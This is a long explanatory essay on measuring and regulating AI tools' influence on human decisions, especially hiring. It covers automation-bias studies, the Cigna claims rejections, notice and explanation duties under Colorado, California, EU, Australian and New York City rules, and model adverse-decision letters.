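The numbers in this example are invented. A tool recommends "invite" or "reject" for 2,000 similar files, and a coin toss decides whether the reviewer sees the recommendation. Reviewers agree with the tool in 800 of the 1,000 files where they don't see its recommendation and in 920 of the 1,000 where they do.

Let *a* be the number of files in which seeing the recommendation changed the reviewer's decision to agree with the tool, and *b* the number in which it changed the decision to disagree, perhaps out of distrust. Then *a* − *b* = 120, so at least 120 decisions changed. If *b* is zero, the recommendation prevented 120 of the 200 disagreements that would otherwise have occurred, or 60%. But *a* could be as high as 200, which would make *b* 80 and the number of changed decisions 280. The comparison cannot show where the true number lies between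 120 and 280. The gap of 120 also has a margin of about 30 files either way because of chance differences between the two groups.

Between 720 and 800 of the 920 matches would have happened without the tool, so an auditor who knew only the 92% agreement rate might wrongly conclude that it was making nearly all the decisions. The US Chamber of Commerce's complaint that agreement does not prove influence is sound to that extent. The overall effect of 12 percentage points makes the tool's influence look too small, because it averages in hundreds of easy files on which everyone agrees. Where a reviewer would have disagreed with the tool, its recommendation changed most of the decisions.

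An experiment in a Dane County, Wisconsin, court randomised whether a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation before choosing between cash bail and release without a deposit (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). According to a 2024 draft by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 659 of 943 cases without seeing it (69.9%) and in 716 of 948 cases after seeing it (75.5%). If seeing the recommendation never led the judge to decide against it, it changed the decision in about 19% of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed with the tool.

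The tool changed at least one decision in every 18, but an auditor who compared only bail rates could easily miss this. In the same counts, the judge imposed cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the recommendation and 25.6% with it. The rates were close because the recommendation led to cash bail for some defendants and spared about as many others from it. The judge's error rate did not improve with the recommendation.

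One weakness is that a judge who sees the recommendation in some cases may learn what the tool tends to recommend and apply that knowledge in others, which would shrink the measured effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed that this did not happen, and analysed only first arrests to make the assumption more credible. Their result fits the wider evidence from criminal courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed that evidence in *Man and machine* and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

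### Files that nobody opens

None of these measures captures what happened to the 67 applicants whose files the recruiter never opened. If an auditor counts each of them as a decision, the agreement rate for them is a meaningless 100%, and if the auditor counts only files that someone read, they are left out. The recruiter never formed a first judgment to switch from or an estimate to revise. Randomly hiding the score once the recruiter is reading a file comes too late, because the ranking has already determined which files the recruiter reads.

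To measure that effect, the employer would have to randomise the list. It could give some recruiters the applications in random order. An easier method would be to add five randomly chosen files from below 20th place to the pile, without marking them, and count how many the recruiter wants to interview. Five files from one vacancy are too few to show much, but an employer that did this for 50 vacancies would have 250. Research on real hiring offers little help. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study a hiring platform, say that few evaluations compare the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions.

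### Experiments with wrong advice

A score that corrects a recruiter's mistake influences the decision just as much as one that introduces a mistake. Automation bias is the harmful kind, in which people rely too much on an automated output and discount information that contradicts it. To identify it, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) criticises earlier studies for treating every case where someone accepted wrong AI advice as over-reliance, since some people would have made the same mistake unaided.

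The experiment closest to the hiring case comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants performed. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 used a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 used a "generic" tool that used both and favoured men and Germans.

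The professionals followed neither tool closely. Even when a tool graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The tools still changed the results. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair tool showed no preference, and those with the generic tool favoured men. Professionals followed the generic tool as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. A regulator who looked only at the 55% figure could dismiss the generic tool as trivial and miss that it reversed the direction of the bias. Only a few euros per person were at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real hiring.

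Trials with doctors have produced larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically, and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the suggestions for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points.

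Both groups had AI advice, so the trial shows the effect of changing the advice but not of removing it. Some of the 14 points may come from good advice that the first group never received, rather than from bad advice that misled them. A third group without AI would have separated these effects.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much bigger drop. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 images with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

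Other studies report far lower numbers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) put automation bias among users of an AI pathology tool at about 7%, while the tool improved their overall performance. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy were less susceptible. Part of the gap probably comes from how the studies count, because the mammogram percentages cover only images with a wrong suggestion. The circumstances also differed, as the radiologists had just watched the system get ten answers right in a row, and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

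Automation bias also seems to depend on who takes part in the study. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The studies that gave experts a task from their own job found weaker evidence of bias or none. The survey suggests that much of the bias comes from participants who have no reason to check. The mammogram results are a strong counterexample, since the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task.

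Effort is another likely cause, and an important one for recruiters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer errors if a correction took extra work, or if they already viewed AI favourably. A recruiter who wants to challenge a ranking has to open a 21st file, but accepting it takes no further work. Employers that buy several tools face a further risk, because Tsuchiya and Baba found that people relied too heavily on AI advisers that strongly agreed with one another. They also found that a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform.

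### When reviewers correct the system, and when they only appear to

People also reject advice, sometimes rightly. In Dane County, the judge saw the tool's recommendation and went against it in about a quarter of cases. Always following the tool would have produced more errors than the judge made, mostly by imposing bail on people who would not have offended if released.

The Joint Research Centre's professionals had a worse record. Most would have earned more by following either tool every time, and some of their departures from the fair tool reflected their own preferences about gender or nationality. Both groups in *What is Human in Judgment?* rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. An employer therefore cannot show that its human oversight works by pointing to the number of overrides. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates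 two problems. People can follow the tool too often or too rarely overall, and they can fail to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. For example, a recruiter may override a sensible share of scores, such as 10%, but choose the wrong ones.

Better information on the screen can help with the second problem. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a reliability rating and traffic-light colour supplied by three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these cues, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9.

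Evidence from everyday practice is more reassuring but harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had used a chatbot's report from those of doctors who had not, and calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. The result does count against wholesale copying, but it is weaker evidence that individual decisions stayed the same, because in Dane County individual decisions changed while the totals barely moved.

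At the other extreme, review consists only of a signature. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna disputed the reporting. The software was a fairly simple matching program rather than modern AI, but this makes little difference to what the case shows about review. A person cannot read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so no randomised trial is needed to judge the doctors' contribution. A very short time per file is enough to show that no review took place, although a longer time doesn't prove that a review was good.

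Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has found a milder form of the problem in hiring. After talking to a selection of employers, it called for more consistent human involvement, according to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026).

### Tracing an output through an AI agent

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, calling models, looking things up and using other software. Suppose the hiring tool were an agent that looked up each diploma in a database and passed the result to a scoring step. After the diploma error, the vendor would want to know which step caused the low score. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) examines how to identify that step, using an artificial four-step chain for which the answer is known.

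In this chain, a look-up returns 1 or 0 at random. A later step copies that value nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of these two steps' values. Two other steps, one before the look-up and one after it, have no effect. To measure a step's effect, the investigator draws its action again and records how much the outcome changes on average.

The result depends on whether the later steps also get new random draws. Take a run in which the look-up and the copy both returned 1. If all later steps draw again, redoing the useless first step lowers the expected outcome by 0.50, the same amount as redoing the look-up, because the look-up comes later and also gets a new value. The method therefore assigns the same effect to a step that did nothing and the step that decided the case. To avoid this, Mahale keeps the later steps' random draws from the original run. Both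 useless steps then have an effect of exactly zero, and the look-up still has an effect of 0.50.

But a step that influenced the outcome can still show an effect of zero. In about one run in ten, the copying step reverses the look-up's value. Changing the look-up then raises one half of the outcome and lowers the other half equally, so the total doesn't change. If the investigator holds the copying step's value fixed, the look-up has an effect of 0.25. This is like the example of the two fires, where removing one cause makes no difference even though it was active. A step that always makes the same choice will also show zero, because redrawing it never changes anything.

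Different methods can also identify different steps as the cause. An earlier rule, from Shah, picks the latest step with a detectable effect. In 60 test runs, it picked the copying step every time, while Mahale's method found the largest effect at the look-up step in 52 of them. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because Shah's rule finds the point where the outcome became inevitable and Mahale's method finds the step whose action made the difference. A vendor that reports a cause would have to say which of these it means.

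All of this requires replaying a run exactly, which language models do not allow by default. Mahale cites a test in which a model was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Mahale also planned an experiment on a live system but had no access to one, so it remains unknown whether vendors' logs identify the steps that mattered. Even a perfect attribution would explain only the system's output. It could show that the diploma look-up put the applicant in 34th place, but not whether the recruiter would have invited that applicant after reading the file.

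## Telling people that AI is being used

The applicant in 34th place cannot run any of these tests and has no reason to suspect that the employer uses an AI tool unless the employer mentions it. Notice is the first of the five duties and usually the cheapest. The laws differ on who should receive it, when, and how much it should contain.

The decision-maker, as well as the applicant, may need to know that AI is being used. A hiring manager who sees "fit: 62" on an applicant's page may take it for a colleague's rating, and people can't allow for the weaknesses of a tool they don't know they are using. Colorado requires vendors to give their customers instructions and known limitations, but at the employer, only the person who reviews a refusal afterwards must have that kind of information. California addresses the problem indirectly, by not counting a review as human involvement if the reviewer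 can't interpret the output. Regulators, journalists and researchers also need to know, since they can look for patterns that no single applicant would see.

Telling applicants before AI is used gives them time to correct a CV, ask for an adjustment for a disability, or apply elsewhere. A notice above the "submit" button reaches people while they are paying attention, but by then they have little choice. Anyone can read a standing publication, such as a privacy policy or a government register, at any time, but few of the people affected will look for it.

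For some people, a public notice is the only notice possible. Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), gives a fictional example in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026). A job site promotes an engineering firm's vacancy to male graduates first because most of the firm's engineers are men. A woman looking for such a job never sees the advertisement, so she doesn't apply, and the firm has no opportunity to notify her individually.

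### What the main rules require

| Rule | When and how | What people learn | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Before use, individually or by a prominent public notice | That the deployer uses ADMT in the decision, and how to get more information | None |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | Before use | The purpose, the types of personal information, any human role, and how to opt out or which exception applies | Yes, with three exceptions |
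| EU AI Act, Article 26(11), from 2 December 2027 for recruitment | No time set | That they are subject to the use of a high-risk system | None |
| Australia, from 10 December 2026 | Standing publication in a privacy policy | The kinds of personal information and the kinds of decisions | None |
| New York City Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | At least 10 business days before use | That the employer uses a tool, and which qualifications it assesses | Candidates can ask for another process, but the employer can refuse |

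Giving notice before the AI is used is difficult in practice because whether an output influences a decision depends on what the recruiter later does with it. The employer can't know in advance which 20 files the recruiter will open, so it has to notify all 87 applicants, including those whose files the recruiter will read carefully.

Colorado's notice can be very short, because the employer need not describe what the tool evaluates. Employers may post the notice publicly, but it must be "reasonably accessible at points of consumer interaction", and a link only on the employer's own careers page would arguably miss applicants who come through a job board. Hospitals are largely exempt but must still give patients a "general notice of use of advanced technologies", a vague requirement that many kinds of notice could meet.

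California requires more detail and lets people opt out. National Law Review lists three exceptions to the opt-out. A business does not have to offer one if people can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the result. It also does not have to offer one for a tool that only assesses whether to hire or admit someone, or for one that only assigns work or sets pay, provided that the tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The employer in the hiring case would probably rely on the hiring exception. Once it discovered the diploma error, it would struggle to show that the tool worked, but by then it would already have denied people's opt-out requests in good faith.

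An unrestricted opt-out would be hard to run in hiring. If the recruiter reads every opted-out file, any sensible applicant would opt out, because doing so guarantees a reading that 67 of the ranked applicants never got. If the recruiter leaves those files until last, opting out is close to withdrawing.

Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to tell people when a system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. A recital adds that this notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Until these rules take effect, people rely on the GDPR, which requires organisations to disclose solely automated decisions and give meaningful information about the logic involved.

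Illinois has treated failure to notify people about the use of AI in employment decisions as a civil rights violation since January 2026. The statute left the timing and content of the notice to the state's Department of Human Rights, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The department's draft rules would require notice whenever AI influences or facilitates a covered employment decision, and a yearly notice to current staff.

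### Australia's privacy-policy rule

Australia's rule covers a great many programs, but it does not give the people affected individual notice, a right to more information or a right to contest the decision. OAIC describes the rule as less onerous than Western Australia's law. Since 1 July 2026, that law has required the organisations it covers to notify people, explain on request how they use the technology, and let people ask for human intervention.

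The OAIC published its guidance in the autumn. The guidance is not strictly binding, as Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) notes, but it indicates how the regulator will enforce a rule that carries civil penalties. "Computer program" is a very broad term. According to Piper Alderman's *When The Machine Decides* (2026), it includes a spreadsheet formula that ranks clients for aged care, and a chatbot that staff use, with their employer's permission, to draft assessments used in promotion decisions.

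OAIC judges whether a program is a key factor in a decision by considering how heavily people rely on the output, how likely they are to override it, and whether they can see how the program reached it. Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) says machine-learning outputs in significant decisions will generally count as key factors unless people oversee and control them extensively. The employer with 87 applicants would have to disclose its tool. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) lists candidate ranking among the likely uses.

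How much detail a policy needs is less certain. The OAIC does not want technical manuals and lets organisations group similar decisions. But Mondaq infers from the issues paper that a policy should link kinds of information to kinds of decisions, so separate lists of decisions and data might not be enough. Organisations can withhold details whose release would harm their commercial interests, but Piper Alderman explains that embarrassment alone is not a sufficient reason.

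### A bad notice and a better one

Here is a notice that the 87 applicants might receive:

> We may use innovative technologies, including AI, to improve your candidate experience. Our people make all hiring decisions. For more information, see our Privacy Policy.

The word "may" leaves applicants unsure whether the employer uses AI at all, and the notice doesn't mention scoring. The sentence about people making all the decisions is the worst part, because the applicant ranked 34th would believe that someone had read the application. The notice probably doesn't meet Colorado's requirements, since it doesn't state that the employer uses the technology in the hiring decision.

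A better version would be:

> We use software from [vendor] to score every application for this job from 0 to 100. It reads your CV, your diplomas and your answers to our questions. A recruiter sees applicants ranked by score and normally opens only the top 20 files, so your score may determine whether a person reads your application. The software can misread documents, so please type your qualifications into the form as well as uploading them. If you need a different format because of a disability, or want to know more about the software, write to [address]. If we turn you down, we will explain what part the score played and how to ask a person to look again.

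In California, the employer would also explain how to opt out or state which exception it relies on. In an Australian privacy policy, one sentence might be enough: "We use software to rank job applicants from their CVs, diplomas and answers, and a recruiter uses the ranking to choose which applications to read."

The line about the top 20 is the most useful. Colorado's act does not require it before a refusal, and many employers would be reluctant to include it. Even with this notice, the applicant in 34th place might still have been rejected, since they could have typed in the degree and still received a bad score. But they would have known afterwards that a misread document was one possible reason.

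### Public registers

AI registers mostly cover government. Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, launched in 2021, public bodies publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with them. Each record has a short summary and a longer account of who is responsible, what data the tool uses and how people use its output. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. That November, the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the mandate, and a batch of records followed within weeks.

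The EU AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems. The vendor in the hiring case would have to register its tool there, but the employer would have to register only if it were a public authority. An applicant could confirm that the tool exists without finding out who uses it.

Standing public notices are also easy to do badly. For *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner searched the websites of 23 Australian agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions, using simple searches that any member of the public could run. Four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions, nine mentioned the subject without confirming that they did so, and ten didn't mention it. None had published a policy on automating decisions.

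Of the 23 agencies with the authority to automate decisions, four (17%) disclosed that they do so. The compliance rate may be higher, because some agencies may not use that authority. OAIC found outside evidence that two agencies that had disclosed nothing were probably automating decisions. If those two do automate decisions and the other 17 do not, four of the six agencies that automate decisions disclosed it.

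New York City publishes a yearly list of the AI tools its agencies use. The city relies on agencies to report their tools, a practice that came up in a recent state audit, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the March 2026 list was the longest yet.

### Does the argument for notice hold?

The usual argument for telling people that AI is being used is that they are entitled to contest decisions that seriously affect them, that they cannot contest what they do not know about, and that AI makes a distinctive kind of error.

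People can contest an AI-influenced decision only where a law gives them the right to. Colorado requires notice and also gives people a right to correct data and ask for review. Australia's rule creates no such right, so its notices will mainly help people who can already use discrimination law, administrative review or a complaints process.

People can sometimes challenge a decision even if they don't know that AI was involved. An American who is refused a loan can dispute the lender's reasons without knowing whether a person or a program produced them. But employers often give no reasons. An applicant with the right degree who hears nothing will probably assume that others were better, and won't complain that software misread their diploma unless they know that software was used.

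The claim about distinctive errors needs narrowing. Tired or prejudiced recruiters make mistakes too, but each mistake usually affects one file. A faulty tool misreads the same diploma for everyone who holds it, at every employer that uses the tool, and each applicant sees only an ordinary rejection. Any automated rule, however simple, can repeat an error in this way. Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully pursued welfare recipients for debts based on averaged income, a calculation that involves arithmetic, not AI. Australia's wording, "computer program", therefore fits the argument better than a rule limited to AI or Colorado's rule, which excludes spreadsheets without machine learning.

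### Objections

Telling job applicants that AI is being used is more useful before a decision, when the employer has no reasons to give yet and applicants can still type out a qualification or ask for a different format. If the notice arrives with a rejection, the applicant mostly wants to know why they were rejected, and the use of AI can seem like a detail by comparison.

Notices also go unread. Researchers at Cornell University, the institute Data & Society and Consumer Reports studied New York City's law some months after enforcement began. They concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Putting the notice in the application form would help, though the benefit may fade once every form has one. A notice that applicants ignore can still be useful, because a journalist or researcher who finds it can ask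 how the tool performs.

Telling applicants that AI will assess them can change how they present themselves. In 2025 Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse published twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants, which found that people who believed AI would assess them emphasised their analytical side and played down intuition and emotion. Employers may therefore get a distorted picture of applicants even if they only mention that they use AI. Deliberate gaming, such as filling a CV with keywords, depends more on how much the employer reveals. Telling applicants which documents the tool reads gives them little to exploit, but publishing the weights would give them a lot. Applicants with a career coach probably already assume that software will read their CV, so secrecy mainly disadvantages the others.

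The best-supported objection to telling people about AI use is that it puts honest firms at a disadvantage. In thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants, published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who did not. Students trusted a professor who disclosed grading with AI 16% less, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed using it 20% less. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and under several wordings. It fell further when a third party exposed the AI use, so a firm that expects to be found out does better to disclose it first.

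Most of those scenarios involved people using AI for their own work, and grading was the closest to scoring applicants. The experiments also measured how much people trusted someone, not how much they should have. If a tool makes many mistakes, an applicant has good reason to trust the employer less after reading the notice.

Field experiments in recruitment have given mixed results. In a preregistered experiment with a public employer and 2,000 potential candidates, published in 2024, Florian Keppeler found that disclosing the use of AI reduced candidates' interest in the job. But Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci found that AI assessment narrowed the gender gap in completed applications for a technology job. Their survey evidence suggested that women expected less bias from AI assessment.

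The wording of a notice may also affect trust. In a survey experiment, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found that readers had less trust in news labelled as AI-generated, but that listing an article's sources largely cancelled the effect. If that carries over to hiring, the longer notice above would reduce trust in the employer less than a bare mention of AI would.

### New York City's Local Law 144

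A loss of trust harms honest firms most when their competitors can stay silent, as most employers in New York City have. Local Law 144 allows an employer to use a covered hiring tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have been given the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Penalties start at $500.

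For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators recorded what a job seeker would find. Besides the 18 bias audits, they found 13 notices, so only about 3% of the employers had posted a notice. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, and American regulators commonly treat a figure below 0.8 as a warning sign. The good results may partly reflect who chose to publish, because an employer with a bad audit could drop the tool or decide that the law didn't cover it.

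Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies used some kind of hiring software. An applicant to a large company will therefore rarely find an audit to read. The gap does not measure violations, because much of that software may fall outside the law and not all of the companies hire in New York.

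Some employers gave up the tools even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That supports the complaint about honest firms, since cautious employers lost a tool that less careful ones could keep using quietly. Applicants lost out only if the tools were better than the recruiters who replaced them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local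 Law 144 Explained* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the right department.

The Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, noted that the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed nothing. If a department relies on complaints, applicants have to know about the tool before they can complain, and they learn about it from the notice that the employer failed to post.

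The city promised to adopt most of the 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Since then the department has gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) also describes plans for 71 more posts in a staff of 450, and an autumn policy statement warning against harmful uses of algorithms. On 20 October the department proposed a rule to stop firms escaping liability under the city's consumer laws by blaming their technology. WilmerHale mentions no penalty under Local Law 144, and the largest case it describes is a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay.

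## Explaining and reconsidering an adverse decision

The 87 applicants learn from a notice that software will score them, but the applicant in 34th place, once rejected, needs to know what happened to their own application. An explanation can give the reasons for the decision, the role of the AI output, or what would have changed the outcome. Laws differ in which of these they require, and an employer can truthfully supply any one without the other two.

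### One rejection, explained in three ways

Suppose the applicant scored 58 and the applicant in 20th place scored 71. The employer could give this reason: "We found no relevant degree in your application." The sentence accurately reports what the tool found, but the applicant does have the degree and would notice the error at once. The applicant would not learn that only software, and no person, had read the diploma.

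If an employer tells a rejected applicant, "Software scored your application 58 out of 100, and our recruiter opened only the 20 highest-scoring files," the applicant knows that nobody read the application because of its score, but not why it scored 58.

The employer could also write, "With two more years of experience you would have scored 72, and our recruiter would have read your application." The vendor can check this by changing one entry and running the tool again, without knowing how the tool weighs each entry. The statement may be true, but the applicant could spend two years gaining experience when typing in their degree would have been enough. For most refusals, several such changes would have altered the result, and whoever writes the explanation chooses which to mention.

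Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, which summarises a comment filed on Colorado's rules, separates the factors behind a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. In the hiring case, the missing degree lowered the score, but the employer acted on the score because its recruiter had decided to read only 20 files. An applicant could accept the score and still object that nobody read the application. The comment also explains why naming a category of data, such as "employment information", is not enough. An applicant can do little with that, but can check a record of four months' experience against a twelve-month minimum.

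### Adverse-action notices in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender usually has 30 days from receiving a complete application. Saying that the applicant did not meet internal standards or reach a minimum score is not specific enough. But the official commentary lets a lender name a factor without explaining how it hurt the application, so the lender can cite "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had moved in a month earlier.

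The commentary also suggests that a lender using a points system can give as reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, compared with either people who only just passed or all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 5 points for time in the job and 12 for existing debts. If people who only just passed average 15 and 24, debt is the bigger shortfall, at 12 points against 10. If all applicants average 18 and 19, time in the job is the bigger shortfall, at 13 points against 7. So even a simple, fully visible scoring system does not produce a single correct order of reasons.

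The notice required by the Fair Credit Reporting Act names the agency that supplied the consumer report and tells the person how to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. It includes the main factors behind any credit score used, but not the reasons for the decision. An employer must also give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, so the applicant can object while the job may still be open.

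In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a circular that lenders could not use models so complex that the lenders were unable to give specific reasons for adverse decisions. A year later it added that lenders could not simply tick the nearest reason on its sample form. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance, including 67 documents in May 2025. One of these was a 2024 circular that treated many third-party worker scores as consumer reports. Employers and vendors therefore have less guidance on hiring scores, but lenders must still give specific reasons because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require them.

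### Colorado's disclosure after a refusal

The Colorado General Assembly required the 30-day disclosure to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, but did not mention reasons. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would have required deployers to give the principal reasons "with specificity", and a reference to internal standards would not have been enough. If a reason rested on an inference, the deployer would have had to identify the inference and the data behind it, and if it rested on a score, to include the score.

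The draft still required little specificity. It accepted "credit score and length of employment" as a sufficient reason, much as Regulation B does, although a reader could not tell from those words what was wrong with either.

In one of its examples, which matches the hiring case, an employer uses a tool that draws on a consumer report to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. The employer can send the other 77 its federal Fair Credit Reporting Act notice instead of a separate Colorado disclosure if it adds details of the tool and of the applicants' rights. The federal notice does not have to give reasons for the decision, so these 77 people could learn less than applicants rejected by an employer that used no consumer report.

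The October draft dropped the separate duty to give principal reasons, though Mondaq notes that the phrase remained in several examples. Deployers still had to describe the tool's role specifically and accurately, mention any human reviewers, and state whether the tool had worked from incomplete information. Under that draft, the employer might send this letter:

> We did not select you for interview. Software scored your application 58 out of 100, which placed it 34th of 87. Our recruiter opened the 20 highest-scoring applications and did not open yours. You can ask us for the data we used, correct any factual mistakes, and ask for a person to review the decision. [links]

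This letter is honest and probably satisfies the draft if the employer does not know that the tool failed to read the diploma. Adding the sentence "The software found no relevant degree in your documents" would let the applicant find the mistake immediately. Without it, the applicant has to request their data and may wait 45 days for an answer.

The Department had a reasonable case for dropping the duty, because the statute refers to the decision and the tool's role, not to reasons. But legislators also directed the Department to ensure that people receive "meaningful and understandable information", and a refusal without a reason hardly meets that description. August's version served applicants better and had a basis in the statute's text, since a tool's role in a decision arguably includes why its output counted against someone.

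National Law Review's summary of the rules adopted in November covers the 30-day disclosure, correction and human review but mentions no duty to give principal reasons, so the adopted rules probably keep October's deletion of that duty. They may also extend disclosure to more people. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the final text as presuming material influence when an output ranks or scores a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. The quotation omits October's condition that the output be consistent with the outcome. If that condition is gone, the employer would presumptively owe a disclosure even to someone rejected despite being ranked third.

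Until the end of 2030, according to Barnes & Thornburg, the attorney general must generally notify a business of an alleged violation and allow it 60 days to fix it. An employer that sent no disclosure may be able to cure the violation by sending one late, but that won't help an applicant much if someone else already has the job.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

In a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice set out how much detail the GDPR requires. The operator had refused the customer after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached the result, and the company relied partly on trade secrecy to avoid explaining.

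In February 2025 the court held that the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" is a right to an explanation. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

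In the hiring case, the employer would have to explain what information the tool took from the diploma and how that led to a score of 58. It could do so by stating the score the application would have received with a relevant degree. But the right to this explanation depends on Article 22, so it probably covers the applicant in 34th place but not the 10 people whose files the recruiter read.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act would cover both groups if the rejection seriously affected them. It applies to decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of" the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person is fully involved in the decision. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article sets no deadline for this explanation, does not define "main elements", and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It is doubtful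 whether anyone can rely on the article before December 2027.

California also gives people a right of access, but only for decisions made without human involvement that meets the state's three-part definition. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business must disclose the parameters that generated the output, the output, and how the business used it. This is more than Colorado requires in its initial letter, but the person has to request it.

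| Rule | Reasons for the refusal | Part the output played | What would have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes, the principal ones | No | No |
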